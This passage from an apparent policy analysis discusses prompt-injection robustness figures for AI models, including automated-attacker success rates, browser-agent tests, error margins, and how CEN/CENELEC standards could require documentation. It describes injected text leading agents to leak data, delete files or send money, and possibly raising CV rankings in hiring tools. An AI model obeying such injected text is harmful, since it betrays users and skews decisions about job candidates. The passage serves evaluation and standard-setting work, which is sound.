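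Reporting error margins would also change how some results look. With extra safeguards, the stronger automated attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1, which Anthropic calls the lowest rate of any model in that configuration. Claude Sonnet 5 came next at 15.76%. The attempts covered only 40 scenarios, so this difference may be less certain than 8,000 attempts per model would suggest. At least one attack succeeded in 36 of the scenarios against Fable and in 35 against Sonnet.

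In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 environments with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Even if the environments were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of environments where an attack would succeed would be about 2.7%, and it would apply only to attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model.

For the CV tool's provider, the main gap is that neither company's prompt-injection tests measure whether injected text can raise a document's ranking. The scenarios involve agents that leak data, delete files or send money. It makes sense to prioritize these outcomes because they are worse than giving a candidate an undeserved interview. But the provider has to produce the evidence on ranking itself.

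A standard could make such claims uniform. CEN and CENELEC have planned separate subclauses in their cybersecurity draft for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. The committee could require most of the ten elements in those subclauses without setting a single pass mark. It could take the conditions for expiry from the draft's subclause on life cycle triggers. Two providers of CV tools could still choose different limits, but an employer could see the difference.
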